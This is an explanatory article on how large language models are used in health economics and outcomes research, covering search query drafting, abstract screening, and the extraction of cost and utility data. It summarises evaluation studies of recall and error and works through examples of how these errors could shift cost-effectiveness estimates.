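# Generative AI in health economics and outcomes research: where it is used and which tasks carry the greatest risk of error

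## How evidence for health-care funding is produced, and how language models enter it

Health economics and outcomes research (HEOR) is the study of what medical treatments achieve and cost in practice. It is mainly used to help decide whether a public health service or an insurer should pay for a new drug, and for which patients. Since about 2023, researchers in the field have begun using large language models (LLMs) for parts of this work. LLMs are AI systems trained on text that produce text, code or structured data in response to instructions. Researchers use them to find studies, copy figures from published papers, build cost-effectiveness models, analyse medical records and draft submissions. A mistake in any of these tasks can affect the estimate used to make a funding decision, but this is much more likely for some tasks than for others.

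### Who needs the evidence

A company that wants a health service to buy its drug has to show that the drug works and is worth the price. It sends its evidence to a health technology assessment (HTA) body, which judges whether a treatment merits public money. In England that body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and the payer is the National Health Service (NHS). Canada and Germany also have HTA bodies, and in the United States companies send similar evidence to insurers.

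The NHS is legally required to fund treatments that NICE recommends, and normally has three months to start, according to NICE's appraisal manual (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026). The committee can also recommend a treatment only for some patients, or for a limited period while the company collects more data. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year.

### One drug, from search to decision

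Suppose a company has a new drug for advanced lung cancer. Its researchers start with a systematic review, which finds, selects, appraises and summarises all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. They search the medical databases and find, say, 4,000 records. They then screen these records, deciding first from titles and abstracts and then from full texts which ones belong in the review. NICE wants more than one reviewer to assess every record, and wants a log of the reasons for each exclusion. If 40 records remain, the researchers copy the results of those studies into a table (data extraction), judge how far they can trust each study, and pool the results where the studies are similar enough.

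Pooling often relies on indirect comparisons. The company may have tested its drug against an older chemotherapy, while English hospitals now use a different treatment. If other trials compared that treatment with the same chemotherapy, a network meta-analysis can use the shared comparator to estimate how the new drug would have performed against current care.

The trial followed patients for two years, but some will live longer, and NICE wants a time horizon long enough to capture every important difference in costs and outcomes. So the company builds an economic model. This might be a Markov model, which moves a group of patients between health states (stable disease, worse disease, death) in fixed time steps and adds up their costs and health outcomes. In cancer it is often a partitioned survival model, which takes the share of patients in each state from survival curves. With either model,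 someone has to make assumptions about what happens to patients after the trial data end.

Real-world studies use data from routine care, such as medical records and insurance claims, to fill gaps that trials leave. NICE prefers randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, for measuring how well a drug works. It accepts routine data for showing whether trial patients resemble NHS patients, how the disease progresses, and what care people use. For the lung cancer drug, analysts might use hospital records to find out how long patients on the current treatment survive.

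The company writes all this up as a submission. An external group reviews it for NICE, and a committee decides.

### The numbers in front of the committee

Health gains come in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer time in poorer health that people value the same. Each health state gets a utility, a score on which full health is 1 and death is 0, and the QALYs are the time in each state multiplied by its utility, added up:

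$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i u_i \, t_i$$

The utilities usually come from patients' answers to a questionnaire called the EQ-5D and from surveys of how the public values those answers. Utilities depend on the method used to derive them. By August 2026 NICE had moved to a newer version of the EQ-5D. Writing for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) warned in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without lengthening it.

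The committee then compares extra cost with extra health. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the difference in costs divided by the difference in QALYs:

$$\text{ICER} = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta Q}$$

Suppose patients on current care live two years at a utility of 0.6, which makes 1.2 QALYs, and their care costs £20,000 each. On the new drug they live three years at 0.7, or 2.1 QALYs, and their care costs £47,000 each. The drug adds 0.9 QALYs for an extra £27,000, so its ICER is £30,000 per QALY. This example leaves out discounting, which NICE applies to future costs and health at 3.5% a year.

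Whether that is good value depends on the funding threshold, the amount a payer will normally pay for one more QALY. NICE's standard range is £25,000 to £35,000. Until April 2026 it was £20,000 to £30,000, and the rise was the first in 20 years, according to the Office of Health Economics (OHE) in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*. For ultra-rare diseases, the threshold rises to between £100,000 and £300,000. Below £25,000, NICE's committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Within the standard range, it must also consider how certain the ICER is, what benefits the ICER leaves out and how the drug affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the company needs an increasingly strong case.

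Net monetary benefit puts the same information on a money scale. It values the extra QALYs at the threshold, written λ, and subtracts the extra cost:

$$\text{NMB} = \lambda \, \Delta Q - \Delta C$$

For the lung cancer drug this comes to minus £4,500 per patient at a threshold of £25,000 and plus £4,500 at £35,000.

If someone copies the utility on the new drug as 0.8 instead of 0.7, perhaps from the wrong row of a table, the extra QALYs rise to 1.2 and the ICER falls to £22,500, below the range. If they copy it as 0.6, the ICER rises to £45,000. Neither figure would look suspicious on its own.

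### What goes into a language model and what comes out

A prompt is the instruction a user gives an LLM, along with any accompanying material. *A Taxonomy of Generative AI in HEOR* (Fleurence, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a report from a working group of ISPOR, the field's professional society, gives examples for a review of hepatitis C treatments. The simplest prompt asks the model to mark each abstract as relevant or irrelevant by study type, population and outcomes. A "few-shot" prompt adds some abstracts with the correct answers. A "chain-of-thought" prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Better prompts can improve results, so a poor test score may reflect the prompt as much as the model. Fleurence and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate.

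Without a source document, a language model can answer only from patterns learned in training, and this is when it is most likely to invent references. Researchers therefore supply the paper or the patient's notes with the question. When there are too many documents to include, software can first search them and add the most relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This reduces invented content but works less well when the retrieved passages contradict each other.

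A tool for HEOR work is often a general model combined with fixed prompts, a document store and an interface for the reviewer. Some developers also train the model further on examples of the task. Bio-SIEVE, for example, was trained this way to screen titles and abstracts. Tools built on the same model can therefore have different error rates.

Agents are systems in which a model carries out several steps, using the output of each in the next. For instance, an agent might search a database, open the papers, extract the results and run a statistical analysis. *Trust, validation, and accountability* (Fleurence and Chhatwal, 2026) reports that, in the studies it reviewed, models did best on bounded tasks with explicit criteria. Attempts to automate a whole review, from question to synthesis, gave much more variable results.

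An LLM can also give different answers to the same prompt on different days. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer. Users can often reduce this randomness, but answers can still change if the prompt is worded slightly differently or the vendor updates the model.

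None of this applies to the older machine-learning classifiers that reviewers used for screening before LLMs arrived. A classifier learns from records that people have already marked as include or exclude, then scores the rest. It needs new examples for each job, whereas a general model does not. Trowman, Boysen and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities*, attribute AI's larger role in HTA to this change. But a classifier produces only a score, so it cannot make up a reference. Statistics on "AI in HEOR" tend to mix the two. Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, used keywords to collect 2,476 papers from 2010 to 2025, of which 159 concerned generative AI or LLMs and 615 classical machine learning. Only about half of the 2,476 were about HEOR at all.

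### Where researchers use them

The ISPOR working group sorted the uses, some established and some only potential, into four areas.

| Area | Uses of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | Search strategy, screening of abstracts and full texts, assessment of bias, data extraction, meta-analysis, report writing |
| Economic models | Summaries of earlier models, choice of model structure, parameters, code, analysis of structural uncertainty, report writing |
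| Real-world evidence | Data extraction and retrieval, turning free text into structured data, combining text with images or genetic data |
| Submissions | Reports in different styles and formats |

The use of AI is most advanced in literature reviews. Of 1,153 conference abstracts on AI submitted to ISPOR and a sister society between 2020 and 2024, 89% dealt with automating literature reviews and 9% with economic modelling (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*). NICE has since tested AI in modelling, and several agencies have published rules on which uses of AI they accept.

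It is hard to say how much of this reaches funding decisions. Baser cites an audit of 1,391 HTA documents from England, Canada and Germany, of which three disclosed any use of AI. Baser attributes most of the gap between use and disclosure to companies thinking they must disclose who wrote the text but not how they screened the studies. That may well be part of the explanation. But the same article reports a survey of 100 HEOR leaders in which 69% used AI personally and 59% had teams that used it for none of the listed HEOR tasks, so some of the documents probably disclosed no AI use because there was none.

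### How the output goes wrong

The simplest error to describe is omission, where the tool leaves out something that belongs. Fleurence and Chhatwal give an example of people making this error. An AI-assisted workflow found five eligible studies missing from a review by Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews. The review had found no clear effect of special nutrition before surgery on time in hospital. When the five studies were added, the analysis found that patients given the nutrition went home about a day earlier. Because human reviewers also make errors, the fair comparison for an LLM is with them rather than with a perfect reviewer.

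A wrong value is a figure that differs from its source, like the 0.8 above. A figure has the wrong context when it matches its source but is attached to the wrong thing, such as survival at 12 months entered as survival at 24, or one subgroup's result applied to everyone. Context errors are harder to catch because a checker who looks for the number in the paper will find it.

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is output with no source. Walters and Wilder, whom Baser cites, checked 636 references generated by two OpenAI models and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated.

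An LLM can also introduce assumptions that nobody stated. To model the lung cancer drug, it must assume something about the years after treatment stops, and it may assume that the benefit lasts for life. That is a legitimate scenario, but NICE also wants to see one in which the benefit ends with the treatment. The problem arises when the analyst does not know that the model contains this assumption.

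Finally, results can differ between runs. Fleurence and colleagues mention a test in which LLMs varied significantly in how they represented the course of hepatitis C in a Markov model. Each version may look reasonable until someone compares it with the others.

### Judging the risk of a task

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration defines the risk of an AI model by its influence on the result and the consequence of the decision. For each HEOR task, it is useful to ask how often errors occur, whether anyone would notice them, and how much they could change the decision.

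Accuracy, the share of all a method's judgements that are correct, can mislead when few items are relevant. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the method finds. Precision is the share of the items it selects that are relevant. In the earlier example, 40 of the 4,000 records are relevant. A tool that selects 100 records, including 38 of the 40, has a recall of 95%, a precision of 38% and an accuracy of 98.4%. A tool that rejects every record has an accuracy of 99% but is useless because it finds none of the relevant ones.

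This problem also occurs in practice. Baser describes a time-and-motion study of 234 publications in which people working with AI had higher accuracy than people working alone (97.0% against 90.1%) but lower recall (80.6% against 88.7%). AI alone had a recall of 48.4%. Anyone who read only the accuracy figures would have concluded that AI assistance improved every aspect of the review.

A second person can establish the right answer for a screening decision or an extracted number, so an LLM's error rate on those tasks can be measured. Estimates of a new drug's incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) have no error rate, because no patient lives the same life on both the new treatment and the old one, and so nobody can find out the correct figure. It is still useful to test whether an LLM can reproduce a published model, but that model may itself be wrong.

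Many of the best-known results in Baser's review also come from older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude 3.5), all first released between 2022 and 2024. By contrast, *Recipient Minus Donor Body Mass Index Difference and One-Year Graft Function*, a kidney-transplant study from October 2026, reports using GPT-6.1 Sol to help write its statistical code. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it. Newer models probably make fewer simple mistakes, but the size of the improvement in HEOR tasks is mostly unmeasured.

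Some errors are easy to notice, such as code that crashes or a made-up reference that someone tries to look up. A missed trial is harder to notice because nothing in the finished review shows that it is missing. To find it, a reviewer has to go back through the 3,900 rejected records, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Human verification, in which a person checks the whole of an output against its source, therefore takes little time for a table of 40 studies but a lot for a screening run.

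The effect on the decision depends on the drug as well as the task. Baser proposes that companies recalculate the main result with the AI component replaced by the older method or by a plausible worst case, and report whether the ICER crosses the threshold. No existing reporting standard includes this check. In one study, the ICER could easily have crossed the threshold, because the median time before cancer progressed was 30 months based on radiology reports and 23 months based on clinical notes in the same patients.

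At £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's range, the lung cancer drug has a net monetary benefit of £4,500 per patient. An error that adds more than £4,500 to costs per patient, or removes more than about 0.13 QALYs, therefore pushes the drug above the range. Using a utility of 0.65 instead of 0.70 does this, raising the ICER to £36,000. If the drug added only £9,000 in costs, the same error would raise the ICER from £10,000 to £12,000, still far below the range.

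## Searching for studies and deciding which to include

A systematic review can only include studies that its search retrieves. Most searches use a Boolean query, a string of terms joined by AND, OR and NOT. Reviewers split the question into concepts, usually the population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). They join the synonyms for each concept with OR, then join the concepts with AND. A short query for studies of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, in the most common type of lung cancer might look like this:

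```
("Carcinoma, Non-Small-Cell Lung"[MeSH] OR "non-small cell lung"[tiab] OR NSCLC[tiab])
AND (pembrolizumab[tiab] OR lambrolizumab[tiab] OR "MK-3475"[tiab])
```

The "tiab" tag searches for words in titles and abstracts. The "MeSH" tag matches Medical Subject Headings, a fixed list of topics that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers in PubMed, its free database. Lambrolizumab and MK-3475 are earlier names for pembrolizumab, and a query without them would miss any paper that uses only those names.

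### How a language model drafts a query

The simplest way to write a search query with a generative AI model is to give it the review's title and ask for a PubMed query. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Nasser, 2026) uses a chain of prompts instead. The model breaks down the review's objective, identifies the PICO elements, turns them into concepts, adds synonyms and related terms, and then writes the query. This method reached an average recall of 90% on part of one dataset.

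A larger test gave much lower figures. In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025) had ten models write queries for published medical reviews with known relevant papers, then ran the queries in PubMed with the original search dates. Across about 70 reviews, the experts' own queries found 84% of the relevant papers on average. OpenAI's o1, generally the best of the models, found between 43% and 65% depending on the prompt, and GPT-4 found between 12% and 32%. The models wrote narrower queries, so a larger share of the records they retrieved was relevant (11% to 14% for o1, against 2% for the experts). But missing relevant papers is a more serious problem in a systematic review than retrieving irrelevant ones, which reviewers can exclude during screening.

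In a second set of 40 searches, giving one version of GPT-3.5 a relevant paper as an example raised its recall from 30% at best to 64%, close to the experts' 72%. But the 64% comes from whichever example worked best, which a reviewer could not know in advance. Joining the queries from all the examples with OR raised recall to 74%, but the search returned roughly 5,000 records for every relevant one.

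Wang and colleagues examined what went wrong in one search, on rabies vaccination. GPT-3.5 used too few synonyms. GPT-4 and some smaller models required every paper to contain a phrase such as "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". Those phrases describe the review being conducted rather than the vaccine studies it was meant to include, and such queries often retrieved nothing relevant.

A model can also attach the MeSH tag to a plausible phrase that is not on the official list. If the invented heading is joined by OR to real synonyms, the query still runs and returns results. The query would also pass the automatic check in this study, which tested only the brackets, the operators and whether the query retrieved between one and a million records, so someone has to look up each heading. Newer models may need less correction. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes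 a test in which GPT-4 did significantly better than GPT-3.5, particularly at including appropriate headings.

The same prompt can also produce a different query each time. The original ChatGPT experiment found about half the relevant papers with its best prompt, while an attempt to reproduce it, *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024), found at most 15% for the same reviews. Wang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to malformed queries, which the reproduction did not filter out. The variation matters less once a librarian has checked and saved a query, because anyone can then run it again, whether a person or a model wrote it.

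Most of these models are now old. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported that GPT-5 Pro performed comparably to humans at writing search strings. Human searches also vary substantially between librarians and between reviews, according to *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, which compared conventional searches with ones based on word counts.

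### Searching by meaning

Semantic search, or search by meaning, does not need a Boolean query. A model converts the review question and every abstract in a database into lists of numbers called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then ranks the abstracts by how close they are to the question. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *q* for the question and *d* for the document:

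$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Search by meaning can rank a paper on lambrolizumab highly even if the question mentions only pembrolizumab. But every paper in the database gets some score, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Misses are also harder to explain, because a similarity score doesn't show why a paper was missed, whereas a librarian can see which term in a Boolean query excluded it. Achkar, Gollub and Potthast (2026), in *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science*, compared expert queries, LLM queries and search by meaning on 1,212 reviews and found systematic differences in precision, recall and ranking.

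In early 2025, Lau and Golder tested Elicit, a commercial AI tool for literature reviews, on four published reviews (*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, 2025). For each review, Elicit screened the 500 papers it ranked most relevant against the review's criteria. This process identified 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, compared with 94.5% for the original searches.

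Elicit did worst on a review of economic analyses of the cost-effectiveness of programmes to make people in the UK more physically active. The original team had searched fifteen databases and found 50 of the 51 eligible studies, while Elicit found 13. Of the 38 it missed, 27 were not among the 500 papers it retrieved, although 22 of those 27 were in the database it searches. It retrieved the other 11 but rejected them, in some cases because it could not determine whether the study was from the UK. It also accepted nine studies from before 2015 despite an explicit date limit. But across the four reviews, Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original teams had missed, including four fertility trials that were not indexed in MEDLINE or Embase, the two main medical databases.

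*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a study by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues at the ISPOR Europe conference in November 2026, had a much better result. It used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as semantic searches, which found an average of 95.0% of the studies that each review had included. Four of the authors work at Pfizer and four at Elicit. The abstract does not name the tool, but Elicit advertises the same screening figures for its own product.

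The two studies' figures measure different things, since only the 39.5% includes losses at screening. At the retrieval stage, Elicit found between 47% and 77% of the eligible studies in each of Lau and Golder's reviews. The cut-off of 500 papers in that test may explain much of the remaining difference. A 2026 scoping review, *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, used Elicit reports that ranked between 1,000 and 5,000 papers.

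Tang and colleagues do not report the number of records per search or the precision. This makes the 95.0% recall hard to judge, since almost any search can reach high recall if the reviewer is willing to read enough records. They also left out studies without a working digital identifier (DOI), which are probably harder to find. The tool has very likely improved since 2025, but someone independent would need to repeat the earlier test to show by how much.

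### Filtering a whole database

An LLM can also replace part of a search query by reading every record that the rest of the query retrieves. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) tested this for randomised trials in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases as an alternative*. They searched PubMed for "diabetes" and took the 6,377 records from September 2024. GPT-4o-mini read each title and abstract and judged whether the record was the main report of a randomised trial. Two people did the same by hand and found 210 such reports. The study compared the model's specificity, the share of irrelevant records it rejected, with that of Cochrane's standard filter, a list of terms such as "random" that reviewers add to their queries.

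| Method | Records kept | Trials found (of 210) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane filter | 2,197 | 209 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,080 | 210 | 85.9% |

The filter missed a trial whose abstract used the abbreviation "RCT" and no word beginning with "random". The LLM found that trial and halved the number of records left to read. It cost about $0.0005 per abstract, so running it on all 179,000 PubMed records from that month would have cost about $90.

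Tran and colleagues acknowledge that whether a study is a randomised trial was an easy question, because abstracts usually include this information. Abstracts often omit whether a cost study took the health service's perspective, or whether patients had already tried another drug. For harder questions, Tran and colleagues suggest running a keyword search for the disease first and then having the LLM read the results.

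With any of these methods, a study the search missed is even harder to notice than one rejected at screening, because it never appears in the log of exclusions. Reviewers can test a query on papers they already know and follow up reference lists, but both checks favour studies similar to those already found. Lau and Golder could count the studies Elicit missed only because other people had already done the reviews.

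### From eligibility criteria to a decision

For screening, the model receives the eligibility criteria and a study's title and abstract, or later its full text. It returns a decision and often a reason. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) describes each step for five reviews, including one of economic evaluations of heart failure drugs.

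Their prompt divided the criteria into four parts: population, intervention and comparator, outcome, and study design. For each part, the model had to write down the relevant content of the abstract, state whether it matched the criterion, and then answer true or false. A study needed four "true" answers to pass. Missing information counted as true at the abstract stage, because the full text might supply it, but missing or unclear information counted as false at the full-text stage. The team revised the prompts using five example papers per review, aiming to miss no relevant studies, regardless of how much extra reading that caused.

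The three models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024 and early 2025. In the table, each model's first number is for eligible studies it missed at the abstract stage, and the second is for irrelevant records it let through.

| Review | Records | Eligible | Gemini | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mesh to prevent hernias | 3,937 | 18 | 0 / 99 | 0 / 96 | 2 / 16 |
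| Antivirals after kidney transplant | 3,055 | 21 | 2 / 295 | 1 / 325 | 4 / 39 |
| Osteoporosis drugs, routine data | 572 | 44 | 0 / 87 | 0 / 116 | 8 / 66 |
| Statin doses, routine data | 2,890 | 30 | 0 / 105 | 3 / 241 | 7 / 77 |
| Heart failure drugs, economic evaluations | 365 | 68 | 0 / 59 | 1 / 72 | 12 / 31 |
| All five | 10,819 | 181 | 2 / 645 | 5 / 850 | 33 / 229 |

Gemini found 99% of the eligible studies overall, Llama 97% and Qwen 82%. Economic evaluations do not look harder to screen than the other studies. But the review of economic evaluations began with 485 records, and the team dropped 115 because they could not get the full text. Almost a fifth of the remaining 370 were eligible, which is unusually high.

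At the full-text stage, Llama's recall ranged from 93% to 100% across the reviews, Gemini's from 83% to 100% and Qwen's from 67% to 90%. The researchers had restored the studies missed at the abstract stage to measure each stage separately. In a real review, the losses from both stages would add up. Other evidence on full-text screening is mixed. Pietrancosta and colleagues found that GPT-5 Pro was worse than humans at this stage, although it matched them on abstracts. Tang and colleagues report 99.5% recall and 70.1% specificity on 377 full papers.

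Gemini wrongly rejected some studies of patients taking osteoporosis drugs because the papers did not state that the patients had osteoporosis. Llama had trouble when a paper described the comparator only as "standard care". Qwen sometimes required studies to meet all of several criteria when any one was enough. Llama also wrongly accepted a hernia study in rodents on the grounds that it might offer insights relevant to people.

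### What the percentages mean for a review

Suppose a search returns 3,000 records, of which 40 are relevant, and a tool screens them with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It finds 38 of the relevant records and misses 2. It also passes 20% of the 2,960 irrelevant records, or 592, so the reviewer gets 630 records in total. The precision is only 6% (38/630), but the reviewer has 2,370 fewer abstracts to read.

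Accuracy is also misleading here, because this tool scores 80.2% while one that rejects every paper scores 98.7%. A very similar case occurred in a test of 18 models on three medical reviews, which Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) reanalysed in *LLM4SCREENLIT*. A small model, gemma:7b, had 96.2% accuracy on one review despite rejecting all 172 relevant papers.

Madeyski and colleagues want researchers to report lost evidence instead, which is the share of relevant studies that a tool rejects, or one minus recall. In the test they reanalysed, it ranged from 14% to 100%, and in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review it was above half. They also propose weighing the two kinds of error against each other, and use a ratio of ten to one for illustration:

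$$\text{cost} = 10 \times \text{relevant studies missed} + \text{irrelevant records passed}$$

In the example above, the tool's penalty is 10 × 2 + 592, or 612. A tool that rejects everything has a penalty of only 10 × 40, or 400, so it is better by this measure. The tool that finds 38 of the 40 studies has the lower penalty only if a missed study counts for more than about 16 irrelevant records. An abstract takes roughly a minute to read, so a ratio of ten treats missing a trial as equivalent to ten minutes of someone's time. That ratio is far too low for a review that informs a funding decision, though Madeyski and colleagues say that the people who use a review should set the ratio to suit its purpose.

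Precision also depends on the share of records that are relevant. On abstracts, Tang and colleagues report a recall of 96.9%, a specificity of 92.5% and a precision of 70.1%, but 15% of their test records were relevant, compared with 1.3% in the example. With the same recall and specificity, the tool would find 39 of the 40 relevant records in the example and wrongly include 222 irrelevant ones, giving a precision of 15%.

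### Why results vary so much

Some of the variation comes from the prompt. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) tried 515 prompts with three openly available models (Mistral Large and two sizes of Llama 3) on four reviews. On average, recall was 83.6% and specificity was 38.6%. The prompt with the highest recall (98.8%) told the model only that it was "a world-class clinical researcher". With no criteria to apply, the models kept nearly every paper, so specificity was 8.7%. Prompts that included the eligibility criteria had higher specificity than prompts with no information about the review (53% against 28%), but their recall was almost five percentage points lower.

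This does not mean reviewers should leave out the criteria. Looareesuwan and colleagues supplied detailed criteria and still got very high recall from two of their models, probably in part because they also prompted the models to keep a study when its abstract was unclear.

Much of the difference in precision between reviews comes from differences in the share of records that are relevant. In Adam and colleagues' four reviews, average precision ranged from 9% to 40%, while average recall stayed between 82% and 87%. The review with 40% precision had 23 relevant papers among 66, while the one with 9% had 10 among 262.

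A score cut-off that works for one review can also fail on the next. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) had three small models rate each record from 0 to 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best cut-off was 65 in a review about vaccine literacy, 55 in one about vitamins for COVID-19 and 97 in one about an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. In the bacterium review, cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75 all rejected only about 13% of the irrelevant records. The researchers could find the best cut-offs because they already knew which records were relevant, but a team starting a new review does not know this.

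Studies also differ in which records they count as relevant. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' selections with the 26 records that human reviewers had passed at the abstract stage of a review on joint replacement. GPT-5 selected 90% of the 26 on average, GPT-5 Pro 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46%. But the human reviewers rejected 11 of the 26 after reading the full texts, so the models may have been right to exclude some of the records they appeared to miss.

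Recall estimates are also imprecise because most reviews contain few eligible studies. Gemini found all 18 eligible studies in the surgical mesh review, but the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 77% to 100%.

Ranking the records instead of accepting or rejecting them avoids a fixed cut-off, but someone still has to decide when to stop reading. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, used GPT-5 Thinking to rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane reviews. The reviews had included 535 main trial reports, and 79% of them were in the top 15% of the ranking. The lowest-ranked main report came after 89% of the abstracts, and the lowest-ranked supplementary paper, such as a protocol or subgroup analysis, came after 96%. The researchers could not tell why some included studies ranked so low, and concluded that people still need to read every abstract.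 Judging the ranking by its lowest-ranked included paper is a strict test, since one badly ranked paper is enough to fail it, but a reviewer who stopped at 15% would still have missed about a fifth of the main reports.

### The same model on a different day

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) used GPT-5.4 to screen 1,131 records twice with the same prompt and settings. The review covered the social meaning of people's gaze, which is harder to define than a drug trial. The two runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. An average would not show this instability, because the runs found 261 and 262 of the 316 eligible studies.

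The results differed more with how the researchers supplied the records than with the repeat. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the eligible studies when it received the records in files of about 100, but 67% when it received all 1,131 in one file. The researchers did not design the study to prove that file size caused this difference, but it is a reason to be wary of uploading a whole search to a chatbot.

GPT-5 Pro was less consistent in Shin and colleagues' test. It screened the same 26 full papers twice, three weeks apart, and recommended including 11 the first time and 16 the second. Consistent results are easier to get from a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer. Looareesuwan and colleagues got identical decisions from Llama and Qwen in all three runs when they fixed the random seed, the setting that determines a model's random choices. Gemini had no such setting, and its results varied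 slightly.

### How often human screeners miss studies

People also miss relevant studies, especially when they screen alone. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 randomised trial in which 280 participants screened abstracts. A single screener found 86.6% of the relevant records and rejected 79.2% of the irrelevant ones, while two screeners together found 97.5% of the relevant records. In the example with 3,000 records, 40 of them relevant, one person would miss about 5 relevant studies, two people would miss 1, and the tool with 95% recall would miss 2.

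| Who or what screened the abstracts | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 2020 trial, cited by Adam and colleagues |
| Two people | 98% | 2020 trial, cited by Adam and colleagues |
| Three open models, average of 515 prompts (titles or abstracts) | 84% | Adam and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five reviews | 99% | Looareesuwan and colleagues |
| One person, gaze review | 83% | Figalová and colleagues |
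| Two human screenings combined, gaze review | 98% | Figalová and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, gaze review | 83% | Figalová and colleagues |
| Two GPT-5.4 runs combined, gaze review | 87% | Figalová and colleagues |

Only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Gemini's 99% does not show that it screens better than two people, because the reviews were different and human decisions were treated as the correct answers. Studies that both the reviewers and the model missed do not appear in the figures.

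The gaze review gives a fairer comparison because people and models screened the same records. GPT-5.4 did about as well as one person, but a second human screening helped much more than a second model run. The lead reviewer found about 83% of the eligible studies, as did a team of four assistants who divided the records among themselves. Together they missed only 6, while the two GPT-5.4 runs together missed 40. This is partly because the two human screenings combined kept more records, 647 against 548. The main reason is probably that the model made many of the same mistakes twice, whereas different people make different ones. One caveat is that the lead reviewer also judged which studies were eligible.

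### When a missed study changes the result

Recall counts every study equally, but a pooled result does not. In the simplest kind of pooling, each trial has a weight that depends on how precise its result is. Let θ₀ be the pooled result without the missed trial, θₘ the result of that trial, and *s* the share of the total weight it would have had. Then including it gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + s\,(\theta_m - \theta_0)$$

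Suppose the trials a review found show an average survival gain of 4 months, and a trial it missed showed a gain of 1 month. If the missed trial would have 5% of the weight, including it lowers the pooled gain to 3.85 months, which hardly matters. If it would have 40%, the gain falls to 2.8 months. A missed trial matters most when it is large, when its result differs from the others, or when there are few trials, as is common for new drugs. In a network meta-analysis, the missed trial may also be the only link between two treatments, and without it the company cannot compare them.

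Missed studies do more damage when they have something in common. For example, the five studies missing from the Cochrane review of nutrition before surgery all belonged to the same analysis. LLMs may well miss groups of similar studies. Looareesuwan and colleagues found that Llama tended to miss studies that used routine data to imitate a trial. If such studies show smaller benefits than randomised trials, leaving them out makes a drug look more effective, and a high overall recall would not reveal the problem.

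Missing a supplementary paper can also matter in health economics, even if the review includes the main report of the same trial. Longer follow-up and quality-of-life results often appear in a separate paper, and the economic model needs both. Researchers often use a review of economic evaluations to choose a structure and inputs for their own model rather than to pool the results, so if they miss a study, they may never consider a more suitable model or a less favourable cost estimate.

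## Extracting numbers from published studies

After screening, reviewers copy the results of the included studies into a table, which supplies many of the economic model's inputs. LLMs extract simple facts, such as a study's country or sample size, fairly well. They do worse on costs and utilities, which a cost-effectiveness model requires.

### From a PDF to a table

*AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review of the Economic Burden of Pneumococcal Disease* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from the drug company Merck and a software company used GPT-4 models to review studies on the costs of a group of bacterial infections that includes pneumonia and meningitis. The team first defined 13 fields, such as country, sample size and direct costs, and wrote a description of each. In the description of direct costs, they also asked for the unit, such as "mean cost per year"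 or "total cost for a cohort".

Software then converted each PDF to text. The model was prompted first to list every group of patients in the paper and then to extract the economic results for each group. For every result, the model returned the group, the field, the value and the passage it came from. The interface highlighted that passage in the paper so a reviewer could check and correct the value.

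Long tables with several rows of headings caused errors in the conversion to text, so the team gave each table to GPT-4o as an image instead. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, calculated here for extracted values instead of studies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

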